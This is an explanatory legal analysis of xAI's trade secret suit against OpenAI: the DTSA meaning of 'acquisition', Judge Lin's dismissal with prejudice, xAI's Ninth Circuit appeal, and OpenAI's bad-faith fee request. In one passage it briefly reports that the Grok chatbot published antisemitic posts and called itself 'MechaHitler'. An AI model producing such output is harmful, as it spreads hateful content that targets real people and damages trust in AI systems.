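The Next Web reports that Judge Lin also dismissed the complaint because xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which isn't misappropriation under the DTSA. heise online goes further, reporting that OpenAI would have done nothing unlawful even if it knew that Li had obtained xAI's secrets illegally and was passing them on, because the law forbids only active acquisition, use and disclosure.

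That is too broad as a general statement of the law. Knowing acquisition is enough under the DTSA, even without use, and the statute's definition doesn't contain the word "active". If a thief offers a company stolen source code and the company knowingly accepts it and stores it on its servers, the company has misappropriated the code, even though the thief approached the company first.

The reported point makes more sense as a claim about what "acquisition" means. The California court in *Silvaco* thought the word implies deliberate conduct to get control of something. On that view, a recipient doesn't acquire a secret merely by receiving it and knowing where it came from. Someone who finds a parcel on his doorstep and realises it is stolen has done nothing wrong unless he takes it inside and keeps it.

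A job interview doesn't fit this comparison well. An interviewer has usually invited the candidate to speak, and an engineer who hears and understands a method can't give it back. But if listening alone counted as acquiring a trade secret, a company could become liable because a candidate blurted one out and the interviewer knew enough to recognise it.

A better question is what the interviewer did next. If she realises that the candidate is revealing a secret and changes the subject, holding her company liable would be harsh. But if she instead asks him to go back a slide and explain the settings, she is deliberately getting the secret, and it shouldn't matter that he volunteered the first part.

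Lin probably didn't need to decide any of this. She had already found no facts suggesting that OpenAI knew it was hearing a secret, and that was enough to defeat the claim. The difference between active and passive would decide a case only if the plaintiff could show that the listeners knew. So this ruling probably won't be much help to a later defendant who knew it was hearing a secret.

### Which gaps xAI filled

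In February Lin had been fairly specific about what was missing. The new allegations compare with her objections as follows:

| What was missing in February | What xAI offered in March | What was still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A request for secrets | Questions about Li's past work, and a motive for wanting Grok 4's methods | The questions were routine, and the motive also fits ordinary hiring |
| A description of the secrets in the presentation | Slides, and an xAI employee's view that some contained trade secrets | The description was too vague, and xAI didn't allege that Li showed OpenAI these slides |
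| A sign that OpenAI knew what it was hearing | The words "confidential material" on the first slide | The words had other possible meanings |
| Use or disclosure of a secret by OpenAI | No such allegation, by heise online's account | Everything |
| Misuse by someone working for OpenAI | A complaint centred on Li | Li never worked there |

xAI made some progress on what Li knew and what he had prepared. It made very little on what OpenAI asked for, understood or did, and that was the problem Lin had identified in the first place.

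### Why Lin refused another attempt

Federal judges are supposed to let plaintiffs correct their complaints freely. They can refuse if a plaintiff keeps failing to fix the same defect, or if another attempt would be futile. *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit* (Swift, 2026) reports that Lin thought another attempt would be "futile" because xAI's claims had too little connection to OpenAI.

An amendment is futile if it couldn't save the claim. Lin probably meant that xAI had no fact to add that would save this claim, not that no fact could. A single message asking Li for Grok 4's training code, for example, might well have been enough. xAI came close to conceding that it had no such fact when it asked again for permission to refile in six months, hoping that its suit against Li would produce evidence against OpenAI by then. Lin replied, much as she had in March, that xAI should have had its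 evidence before it sued.

Because the dismissal was with prejudice, xAI can't file the same claims again. If a damning message turned up in the Li case, xAI could ask the court to reopen the judgment. It would generally have to ask within a year and show that it couldn't have found the message earlier with reasonable diligence. Lin has told xAI more than once that it should have investigated sooner, so she might be hard to persuade. xAI could answer that Li had invoked the Fifth Amendment, which diligence would not have overcome. Claims Journal reports that Li has denied wrongdoing.

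### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

xAI filed its notice of appeal on 13 July 2026, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A notice of appeal is a short document that identifies the ruling a party is challenging. The arguments come later, in written briefs.

An appeals court reviews this kind of dismissal *de novo*, meaning its judges read the complaint themselves and owe no deference to the trial judge's conclusion. Like Lin, they assume that the alleged facts are true. *De novo* review helps xAI because much of Lin's ruling rests on her sense of what recruiters and candidates normally do, and three other judges may disagree.

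The appeals judges will be reading the Second Amended Complaint, so xAI can't rely on facts it took out when it narrowed its case to satisfy Lin. It has probably lost the UCL claim too. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff that gets permission to fix a claim but leaves it out of the next complaint has normally given it up.

The refusal to let xAI amend again is harder to overturn. The Ninth Circuit generally reviews such refusals only for abuse of discretion, and it gives the trial judge more discretion when the plaintiff has already had chances to amend. It would decide for itself whether Lin was legally right to call an amendment futile, but xAI would still need to explain what it would have added.

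xAI's best argument may be about the rule for choosing between two explanations. Lin required facts tending to rule out the innocent one, and xAI could ask the Ninth Circuit to apply its more lenient rule from *Starr* instead. xAI would still have to convince the judges that its own explanation was plausible to begin with, and an interviewer's question about past work is a weak place to start.

xAI would gain nothing by winning only on passive receipt. The appeals court can uphold a dismissal for any reason that the record supports, and OpenAI's apparent lack of knowledge would be reason enough. To revive the case, xAI has to win either on inducement or on both knowledge and acquisition, and in either case the judges must also accept that it described a trade secret. Even then it would only get the discovery it has wanted from the start, and it would still have to prove its claims.

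### OpenAI's request for fees

Hours after xAI gave notice of its appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to rule that the suit "should never have been filed", The Next Web reports. OpenAI had been preparing to ask for legal fees since the beginning. One of the fourteen defences it raised in October 2025 was that xAI's claims were "frivolous, unreasonable, and brought in bad faith", Tishler points out.

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The DTSA makes an exception in 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3)(D), under which a court may award reasonable fees to the winning side if the other side made its misappropriation claim in bad faith. The winner can use circumstantial evidence to show this. (The same provision lets a trade secret owner recover fees from someone who misappropriated its secret wilfully and maliciously.)

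The statute doesn't define bad faith, so federal judges in California often borrow a two-part test that state courts developed under CUTSA. First, the claim must have been objectively specious, meaning it appeared to have merit but had no evidence behind it. Second, the plaintiff must have brought the claim, or kept it going, for an improper purpose, such as hurting a competitor.

The claim in *FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009) failed on both counts. FLIR, which makes infrared cameras, sued two former managers who were planning a competing company. It had no evidence that they had misused its secrets, and argued largely that they inevitably would. Their talks with a business partner ended after FLIR sued. The trial judge found that FLIR had brought the suit in bad faith and ordered it to pay about $1.6 million in fees and costs. A California appeal court upheld the award.

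Losing a motion to dismiss doesn't satisfy either part of this test, which The Next Web rightly calls a much higher bar than "being wrong twice in front of the same judge." Lin decided that xAI's allegations didn't state a valid claim, but she didn't decide what evidence xAI had or why it sued. A company can sue in good faith even if it suspects the wrong defendant or can't show that it has the right one. By requiring bad faith, Congress showed that it didn't want every losing plaintiff to pay.

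OpenAI argues that xAI sued to discourage its staff from joining a competitor, not to protect real secrets, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). OpenAI's earlier *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* attributes the departures from xAI to Musk's management style, an unmanageable workload and doubts about the company's future. It adds that many people left around the time Grok published antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

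This argument has some merit. The complaint that Lin dismissed in February included two people whom xAI accused of nothing except leaving for OpenAI, and an engineer thinking of leaving would notice that. OpenAI has also called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing campaign of harassment". In May 2026 Musk lost a separate case over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit, but the jury found that he had sued too late, so the loss is poor evidence about xAI's motives here.

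OpenAI's best evidence that the claim was specious probably concerns the recruiter's link, which xAI had hinted Li could have used to deliver stolen code. If OpenAI is right that xAI already knew from Li's email that the link led to recruiting paperwork, then xAI encouraged the court to suspect something that xAI had good reason to think was false. Lin did not need to weigh OpenAI's evidence about the link when she dismissed the case, but she can consider it when deciding a request for fees.

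xAI can answer that it had a real theft to complain about. By its account Li admitted taking its files. Lin herself had issued the temporary order against him, and she wrote in February that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees. A company whose engineer copies its source code while arranging to join a competitor has an understandable reason to suspect the competitor. FLIR had nothing comparable.

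xAI also tried to improve its case. Beck Reed Riden describes the complaint of October 2025 as adding detail on each element of the claim, and in March xAI dropped much of what Lin had found useless. A company that only wanted to intimidate its staff would have had less reason to do that.

OpenAI can reply that evidence against Li isn't evidence against OpenAI, which is why Lin dismissed the case. Its argument is strongest for the period after February, when xAI knew what was missing and asked for six months to look for it. But Lin had invited xAI to file a new complaint, and it's hard to call xAI dishonest for accepting. Unless OpenAI has evidence that xAI knew its accusation was baseless, Lin would have good reason to refuse the request.

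Judge Lin can rule on the fees while the appeal is pending or wait for the Ninth Circuit's decision. If the appeals court revives the case, OpenAI will no longer be the winning side and will lose any award that depends on the dismissal.
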